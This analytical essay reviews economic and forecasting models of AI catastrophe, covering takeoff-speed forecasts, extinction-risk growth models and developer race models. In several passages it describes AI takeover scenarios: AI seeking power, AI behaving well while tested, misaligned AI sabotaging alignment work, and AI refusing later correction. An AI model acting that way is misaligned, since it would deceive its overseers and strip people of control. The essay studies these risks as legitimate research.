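Pindyck's criticism supports the defenders of omission on one point, because a made-up damage function for AI would have the same faults. AI researchers would have even less evidence to use than climate economists, who can at least estimate the warming from physics. But Pindyck still wanted economists to account for catastrophe, by having experts agree on a few rough probabilities and putting them into a very simple calculation. In his example, there is a 20% chance that output falls by 10% in 50 years' time, a 10% chance that it falls by 30%, and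 a 5% chance that it falls by 50%. The expected loss is 7.5% of output. Avoiding that loss has a present value of 1.7% of that year's output at a discount rate of 3% a year, and 4.6% at a rate of 1%. Anyone can see the guesses behind the calculation and change them.

Pindyck accepted the early climate models as teaching tools but objected to using them to find the best policy. By that standard, GATE is a reasonable way to learn how investment and automation reinforce each other, but it can't show how fast society should automate unless someone estimates the danger separately.

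### When readers forget the condition

The main objection to leaving catastrophe out is that readers remember the growth rate and forget what it depends on. Pindyck gives a 1970s example, *The Limits to Growth*, which warned that the world would soon run out of resources. He thinks its argument ignored basic economics but looked scientific because it used computer simulations. A reader who forgets GATE's conditions could take the planner's enormous immediate spending on AI as a recommendation, or mistake growth in the worlds that avoid disaster for average growth across all worlds.

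Epoch AI's wording sometimes makes it easier to read its model's results as more than a conditional forecast. The announcement, *GATE*, warns against treating them as precise predictions, but also presents them as dynamics "that we are likely to see play out in AI". The technical paper offers the model to policymakers and expresses hope that further work will sharpen "our ability to forecast and navigate AI's impacts".

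Defenders can reply that every conditional forecast risks misleading people, and that a made-up probability of disaster might mislead them more. Readers who saw a 2% hazard rate in the equations might assume that someone had measured it, and stop worrying about whether the true figure was 20%. This is a good argument against putting a number into GATE, but the report could still say beside the growth figures that they assume AI stays under human control, since that requires no data.

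## The case for judging risk by the length of takeoff

A takeoff model can estimate how long takeoff will last, and many readers use that length to judge the danger, though the model can't give a probability of disaster. This lets a forecaster give an idea of the risk without modeling any harm. But the model doesn't connect length with danger, so that connection needs a separate argument.

### Why the length might matter

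In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson lists five reasons to care about the speed of takeoff. Only two, warning signs and time for alignment research, are mainly about misalignment. A slow takeoff leaves more time between clear evidence of danger, such as an AI system caught seeking power, and the point when people can no longer regain control. More people would also be paying attention. Researchers would have longer to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but can't yet threaten humanity. Davidson expects this research to be especially valuable because its results are more likely to carry over to the dangerous systems.

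His concern about concentration of power applies even if every AI system does what its owner wants. In a fast takeoff, AI progress has less time to spread around the world, so a single company or government is more likely to get far enough ahead to dominate everyone else. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, describes a similar danger in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He thinks a fast takeoff could bring a moment when the future depends on the choices of a few people.

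Davidson's other two reasons are more about how to prepare for AI than how dangerous it is. In a slow takeoff, early AI could transform the world before the most powerful systems arrive, for instance by giving attackers or defenders the advantage in hacking. Detailed plans made now might be useless in that world. The speed of takeoff also affects when powerful AI arrives.

These reasons can conflict. If a government merged all the leading AI companies into one project and slowed it down, researchers would have more time for alignment, but power would be more concentrated. The length of takeoff would reflect only the extra time.

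### How long forecasters expect takeoff to last

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. He put the chance of this taking under three months at about 10%, under a year at about 25%, under three years at about 50% and under ten years at about 80%. These estimates assume that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100, and he warned that further evidence could easily change them.

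These estimates also depend heavily on when takeoff is taken to start. Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before the wider economy, so research would already be moving faster by the time AI could do 20% of all cognitive tasks. When he timed the automation of AI research alone, from 20% to 100%, his estimate of the chance of a takeoff under a year fell to about 10%. His guess about how much computation it takes to train such AI mattered even more. If the requirement were 100,000 times lower than his central estimate, he would put the chance of a takeoff under a year at about 40%.

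The AI Futures Model measures takeoff from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. In December 2025, with Lifland's settings, it gave a 26% chance of a takeoff shorter than one year and a 43% chance of one shorter than three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% for his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. In the AXRP interview, published in August 2026, he gave a median of two years and about an 80% chance that takeoff would take less than ten.

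That month the AI Futures Project also slowed the model's takeoffs somewhat by accounting for the fact that developers must train a new system before they benefit from better algorithms. Its forecasters still adjusted the results by hand. Brendan Halstead capped the length of takeoff at two, five or ten years in most of his simulations, to allow for automated chip production. In a quarter of them he also set a minimum of six months, in case real research has delays that the model leaves out.

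The group's forecasts changed sharply in November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both forecasts come true, only months may separate the two milestones. They also cite a simple model by Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if better software alone can keep progress accelerating.

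Lifland and colleagues base their call for an urgent pause or slowdown on both their forecast dates and their belief that companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace the companies' own researchers. The dates alone don't justify the call, because someone who thought alignment was nearly solved could accept all of them without alarm.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. But Mowshowitz says he hasn't seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it that year. He reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher long associated with the case for slow takeoff, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better.

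### A simple link between length and risk

A small calculation shows what someone has to assume to get from a length to a probability. Suppose researchers must finish a certain amount of alignment work during takeoff, and people lose control of AI if they don't. Nobody knows how much work that is. Say there is a 50% chance that it would take more than three years at today's pace, a 25% chance that it would take more than six, and so on, halving every three years. If takeoff lasts T years and the pace stays the same, then

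chance of failure = 2^(−T/3)

Under these assumptions, a one-year takeoff fails 79% of the time, a three-year takeoff 50%, and a ten-year takeoff 10%, so the length of a takeoff is an excellent guide to its risk.

But the pace of alignment research probably won't stay the same. Takeoff may be fast because AI does much of the research, and AI could do alignment research too. Suppose completing takeoff requires research on AI capabilities that would take ten years at today's pace. If AI makes this research ten times faster, takeoff lasts one year. If AI also makes alignment research ten times faster, researchers still get ten years' worth of alignment work done in that year, and the chance of failure stays at 10%.

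AI might also speed up alignment research, but by less than it speeds up capabilities research. The middle row of the table assumes that the alignment speed-up is the square root of the capabilities speed-up, so when capabilities research goes ten times faster, alignment research goes about three times faster.

| How much AI speeds up alignment research | One-year takeoff | Three-year takeoff | Ten-year takeoff |
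|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 79% | 50% | 10% |
| By the square root of the speed-up in capabilities | 48% | 28% | 10% |
| As much as capabilities | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The chance of failure in a one-year takeoff therefore ranges from 10% to 79%, depending on how much AI speeds up alignment research, which a takeoff model doesn't include. The gap is large even with smaller speed-ups. In Davidson's simulations, AI's help with research makes takeoff about 2.5 times shorter, so a three-year takeoff would have taken seven and a half years without that help. If alignment research gets the same help, the chance of failure falls from 50% to 18%.

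Alignment research may lag behind capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can often tell whether an idea worked by checking if the AI scores better on a test. A good score on a test of honesty is less informative, since a dishonest AI might behave well because it is being tested. AI systems that do alignment research could also be misaligned, and hand over work with flaws that people can't spot. On the other hand, both kinds of research involve a lot of programming and running experiments, which AI is already good at. Companies could also assign more of their AI workers to alignment.

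It also matters why a takeoff is short, because two models could both predict a one-year takeoff and imply very different risks. Davidson thinks the biggest influence on its length is probably how much harder it is to build AI that can do every cognitive task than AI that can do 20% of them. If the difference is small, takeoff could last a year without much help from AI. Alignment researchers would get about one year's work done in that year, and the chance of failure would be 79% again.

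### Which length to measure

The time that matters for safety ends when people can no longer regain control, which may be well before takeoff ends. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expected AI to be able to do more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity. Suppose the danger begins just above 60%, and AI takes four years to get there from 20% and another six to reach 100%. Takeoff then lasts ten years, but people have only four to make AI safe. In the calculation above, if AI doesn't help with safety work, having four years instead of ten raises the chance of failure from 10% to 40%.

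Judging takeoff by its effect on the economy can be even more misleading. Christiano called takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would mean average growth of 19% a year during the four-year period, about six times the recent rate. Davidson uses a similar measure, the ratio between one doubling time of world output and the next, and counts ratios of 4 or more as fast and 2 or less as slow. Each of the five doublings since 1913 had a ratio below 2. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 during the transition to advanced AI, but gave more than a 20% chance to a ratio above 8.

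Anyone can check a measure like this against published statistics, but economic growth can lag far behind what AI is able to do. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years. If AI was aligned, he thought people would take about ten years to put it to work on nearly all economic tasks, because of regulation, caution and resistance from workers. Someone watching only the economy could think takeoff was still in its early stages when AI was already able to seize power. Davidson gave about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion when it first became able to disempower humanity.

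### Whether a slower takeoff is safer

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that if takeoff is slow, many alignment problems will first appear in AI systems that are commercially important but can't yet take over, so companies will have business reasons to work on them. If takeoff is fast, the danger may never look much more obvious than it does now, and people who already worry about it will have to do most of the research. He also argues that several years with roughly human-level AI would give people new ways to deal with superintelligence, including large amounts of AI labour for alignment research.

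This argument works best for faults that show up early. If an AI customer-service agent keeps lying to customers, the company that sells it will want to fix the lying. But if AI systems behave well until they are able to take over, a longer takeoff may only give people more time to grow confident in them. Companies may also fix the behaviour that customers complain about without fixing its cause.

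A drawback of slow takeoff is that AI usually starts to speed up research earlier, so the most powerful AI arrives earlier too. Christiano made this point in 2018, and Davidson later quantified it. In his model, if the difficulty of building AI that can do every cognitive task stays the same, making takeoff two years shorter delays that AI by three years, so takeoff starts five years later. Alignment researchers lose two years of work during takeoff but gain five years before it. By the simple calculation above, the faster takeoff is safer if a year of early work is worth more than 40% of a year during takeoff. Early work could easily be worth less than that if the dangerous systems turn out to be very different from today's.

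Early work matters most if takeoff is fast, because there will be little time to catch up. Lifland told AXRP that slower takeoffs feel less pressing to him partly because people can do something about them later. This is a reason to plan for fast takeoffs now, whether or not they are more dangerous than slow ones.

A longer takeoff also gives more people access to powerful AI while the world is still adapting to it. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* considers a similar case, in which AI spreads widely before it begins to improve itself rapidly. More groups might be able to make biological weapons, but AI might also improve defences against them and help governments make better decisions. The essay concludes that the benefits outweigh the risks.

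If they don't, they could reverse the case for slow takeoff. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone uses AI to cause a catastrophe during takeoff. If AI speeds up alignment research as much as capabilities research, the total chance of catastrophe rises from about 12% in a one-year takeoff to 26% in a ten-year one. If AI doesn't speed up alignment research at all, the total chance falls from about 80% in a one-year takeoff to 26% in a ten-year one.

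Slowing AI down on purpose differs from discovering that it is naturally slow, because a deliberate slowdown doesn't make powerful AI arrive earlier and governments can use the time to add safety rules. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a deliberate slowdown, in a scenario where the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, the aim is to buy time for alignment, share the benefits of AI and avoid concentrating power in a few hands. But ten years without alignment work would reduce risk only if society became better prepared in other ways.

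Much of the disagreement is about how hard alignment is, so people who accept the same takeoff forecast can draw different conclusions about the danger. If the work is ten times harder than in the calculation above, so that there is a 50% chance of it taking more than thirty years, a one-year takeoff fails 98% of the time and a ten-year takeoff fails 79% of the time. If it is ten times easier, even a one-year takeoff fails only 10% of the time. As Shlegeris understands Yudkowsky's view, humanity would probably be doomed even if it paused for ten years and could use human-level AI to work on aligning superintelligence. Shlegeris disagrees, and thinks such a pause could help a great deal. Barnett and his co-authors are even more optimistic, because they expect developers to fix problems by trial and error.

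## The case for putting extinction risk into growth equations

Knowing how long takeoff will last doesn't help anyone decide how much extinction risk to accept for faster growth. Economists who want to compare the risk with the benefit add a hazard rate to a growth model, so that one calculation includes both the extra income and the chance of extinction. The best-known example is Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*.

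### When to stop

In Jones's first model, society runs an AI for T years. Consumption grows at rate g, and the AI causes human extinction at a hazard rate of δ. Consumption per person therefore reaches c = c₀e^(gT), where c₀ is today's level, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). To keep the problem simple, Jones has all the growth and danger arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount every year forever. The planner chooses T to maximise

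e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here u(c) is the welfare a person gets from a year of consuming c, and death counts as zero. Population and the discount rate only multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the choice.

Running the AI a little longer adds welfare at the rate g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the welfare from one more dollar of consumption. It also loses welfare at the rate δ × u(c), because everyone might die. The planner should stop when the gain equals the loss, which happens when

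v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and estimates yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6 today.

Suppose the AI raises growth to 10% a year and the hazard rate is 1%. Then g/δ is 10, and the planner runs the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on relative risk aversion. If it is 1, welfare is logarithmic, and with today's consumption set to 1 it is

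u(c) = 6 + ln c

In this case v equals u, so it reaches 10 when ln c is 4. Consumption is then 55 times today's level, which takes 40 years to reach. The chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts a 33% chance of extinction.

If relative risk aversion is 2, the formula becomes

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

Now v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today. That takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% chance of extinction.

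At a hazard rate of 2%, g/δ is 5, below today's v of 6, so the planner shuts the AI down immediately in both cases. With logarithmic welfare, raising the hazard rate by one percentage point therefore reduces the time the planner runs the AI from 40 years to zero, and nobody knows what the hazard rate is.

### Why curvature matters so much

Both planners value a year of life today at 6. They differ only in relative risk aversion, which sets the curvature of the welfare function. With logarithmic welfare, every doubling of consumption adds 0.69, however rich people already are. At a relative risk aversion of 2, the first doubling adds 0.5 and the second 0.25. Welfare can then never rise above 7, so a person can gain at most 1 from growth but would lose 6 by dying.

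In Jones's second model, AI brings a one-time risk of extinction at the start and faster growth afterwards. The model solves for the largest risk worth taking, so he doesn't have to assume a hazard rate. If AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, the planner accepts up to a 35% chance of extinction when welfare is almost logarithmic, but only 4.9% at a relative risk aversion of 2 and 1.9% at 3.

Even infinite consumption would raise the cautious planner's limit only to 7.1%, at a relative risk aversion of 2. Ordinary growth of 2% would already give a discounted average welfare of 6.5 a year, and infinite consumption would raise that only to 7.

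Longer life raises the acceptable extinction risk much more than higher consumption does. Suppose AI also halves the death rate from other causes, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100. The largest acceptable risk then rises from 4.9% to 29% at a relative risk aversion of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% at 3. This is because extra consumption is worth less to people as they get richer, while extra years of life are worth as much as earlier ones, apart from discounting.

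In Jones's model, a planner who cares more about the distant future takes fewer chances with it only if AI doesn't lengthen life. If AI does lengthen life and the planner barely discounts the future, the planner will accept up to about a 90% chance of extinction. Jones uses a simpler example to show why. If the same number of people are born every year but live twice as long, the total number of years lived doubles, which makes up for a 50% chance of extinction.

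Many readers will think something has gone wrong here, and Jones mentions a possible reason. His planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's risk is the same. Most people probably think extinction is worse, and a planner who agreed would accept only smaller gambles.

Jones leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer and the choice of how much to spend on making it safer. *The AI Dilemma*, an online extension of his model with nearly the same title as his paper, lets the planner pause first. Its author later corrected an error in the code, and the new results show that pausing is optimal for some parameter values.

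*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for when AI reaches a given level of ability if a fixed share of steadily growing resources goes into research. The formula implies that a planner who slows AI down by halving this share delays any milestone by less than the time the resources take to double, because most of the research happens near the end, when resources are largest. If resources double every year, the delay is less than a year.

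### When growth makes society safer

In Jones's model, society can avoid all danger by not using AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start instead from the possibility that existing technology, such as nuclear weapons, could already destroy civilisation. Halting technological development would then be dangerous too. If extinction risk stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and almost no chance of surviving 10,000.

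They first suppose that the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Faster progress then means less time at each dangerous level. If society needs 30 years to get through a stage with a hazard rate of 1% a year, it has a 74% chance of surviving. If it gets through in 15 years, the chance is 86%. Faster progress helps only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero as technology advances, because otherwise catastrophe is certain at any speed.

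Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model gives a reason why the danger might fall. The hazard rate is

δ = k × A^a × x^b

where A is the most that society could consume with its technology, x is the share of this that it actually consumes, and k, a and b are constants. Society gives up the remaining share for safety, for example by banning a profitable but dangerous product or paying for systems that detect pandemics early. Suppose a is 1 and b is 2. If A doubles and people go on consuming the same share, the hazard rate doubles. But if they keep their consumption where it was and use everything extra for safety, x halves and the hazard rate falls by half. The model needs b to be larger than a, since otherwise society could avoid disaster only by letting consumption fall to zero.

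A poor society in this model spends nothing on safety, because extra consumption is worth a lot to it and the future it would protect is worth less. The danger therefore grows with technology. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they give up a growing share of what they could consume to reduce the danger, which eventually falls. The paper calls this rise and fall the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality followed a similar path as countries developed.

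In their example, technology grows at 2% a year, relative risk aversion is 1.5 and the hazard rate today is 0.1% a year. The hazard rate keeps rising for about 25 years and then starts to fall. Humanity has about a 65% chance of avoiding a man-made catastrophe forever. In the long run, the hazard rate declines by only 0.4% a year, and consumption grows at 0.8% a year instead of 2% because most of the gains from better technology go to safety.

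As in Jones's model, much depends on the curvature of the utility function. Humanity can survive indefinitely in this model only if relative risk aversion is above 1. At 1 or below, people value extra consumption too much to reduce the hazard rate fast enough, and catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

When survival is possible, faster growth lowers the total risk because people spend less time at each dangerous level and sooner become rich enough to want safety. But the benefit can be small. In the example, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

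The result is less clear when the danger comes from developing technology rather than from having it. Suppose society doubles the speed of development, so that it runs twice as many risky experiments each year for half as long. If the yearly hazard rate also doubles, as it does in Jones's model, the total risk stays the same. If the hazard rate quadruples, perhaps because hurried developers make more mistakes, the total risk doubles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy can make speed safer even then, because one safety measure, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, may protect against many experiments at once. Protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy doesn't have this advantage. They admit that their equation exaggerates the effect.

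Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth increases the danger from new experiments if the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the number of experiments. The safest growth rate may then be moderate, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger.

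This is weaker support for speeding up AI than it might seem, because the calculations concern faster progress in every technology at once, including those that make people safer. The 2024 paper also gives an example in which safety measures improve on their own schedule, regardless of progress in other technology. At first they improve fast enough for humanity to have a chance of lasting forever, but that chance falls to zero when dangerous technology speeds up and safety doesn't. AI may be closer to this example than to the main model if alignment research can't keep up with capabilities research.

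### Disasters that come later

In Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, the danger and the growth have the same cause. They argue that truly explosive growth requires an AI takeover, because human managers and politicians would otherwise hold the economy back. AI could then cause a disaster immediately because it is misaligned, or later because its goals turn out to be wrong and it won't let anyone correct them. The total probability is

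p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where p₁ is the probability that AI able to do all valuable work arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that it is misaligned from the start, and p₄ that people can't correct it later. If all four are one half, the chance of immediate disaster is 12.5% and the chance of a later one is about 6%.

They also describe how a takeover would change the planner's problem. The AI controls the whole economy's output and maximises some good that people don't need, such as paperclips. Its objective gives it no reason to provide human consumption, so everyone dies. In another version, it values only some of what people need and stops providing something essential, such as fresh water.

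In their main example, relative risk aversion is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The planner accepts AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner requires at least 196 years before it happens. The two thresholds are nearly equivalent because, at this discount rate, everything after the first 196 years has only about 0.28% of the total weight.

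A third kind of danger grows as people consume more, for example through pollution or a loss of purpose in a world run by machines. If the hazard rate keeps rising with consumption, the planner in this example never accepts AI. If the rate levels off, the planner accepts AI only when its maximum is below about 0.009% a year.

The limit of 0.28% is much stricter than Jones's, even though growth is faster and the planner is less averse to risk than in his 4.9% case. Most of the difference comes from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner set welfare at zero when a person consumes just enough to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. This makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Changing only this value to Jones's raises the largest acceptable risk in their example from 0.28% to about 16%.

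Jones's figure is probably the better one to use because it comes from estimates of how much people value reducing their own risk of death. The size of the change also shows that a strict limit may have little to do with AI.

Growiec and Prettner find a strong case for safety even when welfare is logarithmic, which allows larger gambles. Their planner would then give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year in this scenario, so people left with an eighth of their consumption would be back to today's level in about seven years.

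### Waiting to find out

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a disaster less final than extinction. In their model, a new technology can spread through many sectors, and nobody knows whether it will turn out to be harmful. If it does, every sector that uses it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology is. Only some sectors can then go back to the old technology. Schools, for instance, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after learning that chatbots harm students.

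The longer the technology goes without causing a disaster, the less likely it is to be harmful. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is harmful, in which case the hazard rate of a disaster is 10% a year. After ten years without a disaster, the probability that the technology is harmful falls to 27%, and after twenty years to 12%.

A sector should switch when its yearly gain exceeds the expected loss. Say a sector gains 10 units of output a year by switching and would lose 1,000 if it were stuck after a disaster. If half of all sectors would be stuck, the expected loss at the start is 50% × 10% × 50% × 1,000, or 25 units a year, so the sector should wait. The expected loss falls below 10 after about 14 years. Sectors where less can go wrong should switch earlier. Under reasonable assumptions, the whole economy should therefore adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster once people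 are fairly sure it is safe.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that when potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly. Faster improvement makes a disaster worse, and it makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay loses little by comparison. The household in this model is risk-neutral, so its caution comes from the chance of being stuck with the technology after a disaster, not from the curvature of its utility function.

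This advice is almost the opposite of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, mainly because the two models are built on different assumptions about what happens if new technology is delayed. Acemoglu and Lensman treat the old technology as safe, so waiting only means losing some output. They also assume that people learn just as quickly whether or not they use the new technology. If people learn mainly from using it, early adoption becomes more attractive, especially in sectors that can easily switch back to the old technology.

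### Invented numbers and missing failures

All these models can be criticized for needing someone to make up the risk. Jones calls his own hazard rates of 1% and 2% "completely made up". He works around this in his second model, which gives a limit that readers can compare with whichever risk estimate they believe.

Estimates of the risk vary even more than the limits. Growiec and Prettner list estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe from under 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to over 95%, by Yudkowsky. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that AI causes extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at about 3%, while the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from AI at about 10%. Someone using Jones's 4.9% limit would go ahead if they accepted the Metaculus estimate but stop if they accepted Ord's. Both estimates are far above Growiec and Prettner's limit of 0.28%.

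Trammell and Aschenbrenner go further than Jones by making the hazard rate depend on technology and safety policy. They still choose the starting level and the constants themselves, and they don't base any part of the equation on how AI developers behave. According to a summary of his paper *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that an earlier version of the model tied danger to consumption, when the most worrying dangers probably come from technology. The 2024 version ties danger directly to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this answers his objection.

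Most of these models also treat extinction as the only way to fail. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* objects that a planner who counts only consumption, total welfare or survival leaves out much of what would make life good after advanced AI. People might survive in comfort but have no say in how the world is run. Growiec and Prettner mention permanent loss of human control, but in their calculations they assign it the same value as extinction, zero. Acemoglu and Lensman allow for smaller damage, which could include mass unemployment or harm to democracy, but they measure all of it as lost output.

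Adding poverty to Jones's model would be harder than it looks because, at a relative risk aversion of 2, his formula makes welfare negative when consumption falls below a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less and clearly don't think they would be better off dead. The formula may work for people who are getting richer, but it isn't reliable for comparing extinction with a takeover that leaves people alive and poor.

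### Who is the planner?

A model with a single planner also leaves out disagreement about how much risk is worth taking. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from growth and so might accept larger gambles than rich people. In his example with a 1% hazard rate and a relative risk aversion of 2, the planner would run the AI for 4.5 years, but someone who consumes twice the American average would want to stop it immediately, and someone who consumes half the average would want to run it for about 11 years.

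The people who decide may be less careful than either. Growiec and Prettner expect the choice to fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, who seem unusually willing to take risks and may feel that competition forces them to. They therefore repeat the calculations with a relative risk aversion of 1 or less. In their main example, this raises the largest acceptable chance of immediate extinction from 0.28% to 45%. But the calculation still describes a planner, though a bolder one, who can stop everyone from building the AI. A chief executive who expects a rival to build it anyway faces a different problem.

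In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, growth makes people safer partly because a good government spends the extra wealth on safety. They accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could make slower growth safer, and they cite research by Shulman and Thornley, who think governments already do far too little about such risks.

Of the economists discussed here, only Acemoglu and Lensman model companies' choices separately from the planner's. Companies bear only part of the damage they might cause, so they can adopt the technology too quickly, and sometimes in the wrong sectors first. For example, a platform might profit from AI-generated disinformation that does great harm to democracy. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If governments can't set such taxes, banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until people know more about the risk may still help.

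## The case for deriving disaster from a race between developers

Race models derive the chance of disaster from developers' decisions, whereas an economist who adds a hazard rate to a growth equation still has to pick the number. In these models, several developers want to build powerful AI first. Precautions slow them down, and each developer decides how careful to be. Many later models extend the one in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016).

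### How competition produces a disaster

In this model, each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's level of safety is s, the AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

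A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because it would win anyway. All the danger in the model therefore comes from competition.

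Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − e)s. It therefore prefers to overtake when

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the runner-up to undercut it, so it sets its safety level s to Δ/e, or to complete safety if Δ/e is above 1. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e is 0.5, the same lead allows safety of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

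To find the average risk, we need to know how often each lead occurs. With two teams, small leads are more common than large ones, and the probability density of a lead of Δ is 2(μ − Δ)/μ². When e = 1 and μ is at least 1, the average risk is

∫₀¹ (1 − Δ) × 2(μ − Δ)/μ² dΔ

This is 2/3 when μ = 1 and 5/12 when μ = 2. The risk is lower in the second case partly because a quarter of races have a lead above 1, which makes them completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues give a general formula for n teams, which applies when μ is at least e:

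average risk = 1 − μ/(e(n+1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n+1)μⁿ)

With two teams and e = 1, it gives 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 for μ = 1, and 1 − 2/3 + 1/12 = 5/12 for μ = 2.

### Enmity, information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. They thought the last case was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams:

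| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Lowering the enmity between teams or raising μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, never makes the race more dangerous. When μ is high, the most capable team usually wins, so a team gains little by skipping precautions.

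More surprisingly, the race is always safest when the teams know nothing about their capabilities. Suppose two such teams, with e = 1 and μ = 2, are both completely safe. If one lowers its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises by 5 percentage points. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry a 10% chance of disaster. The added risk cancels out the gain, so neither team has a reason to lower its safety. Once the teams learn that they are nearly equal, a small reduction in safety could decide the race, so both have a strong reason to make one.

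A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low. The winner is then dangerous only if every team is weak, which rarely happens when μ is high. If everyone's capability is public, the winner is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close, which is more common, so public information is riskier in the rows where μ is 2. At low enmity and low μ, public information is safer than private information, though not safer than no information.

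More teams usually raise the risk of disaster. With e = 1, μ = 1 and public information, going from two teams to five raises it from 67% to 83%. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, with e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because five teams are less likely to all be weak.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and steering research towards methods where skipping precautions gives little advantage. These suggestions seem sensible even if the percentages mean little. But in the model, a team can always make its AI completely safe if it is willing to fall behind. This leaves out the important possibility that nobody knows how to align a powerful AI, in which case even a developer with no rivals could cause a disaster.

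### Adding luck and time

In the original model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two countries have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A score advantage of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88% chance when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

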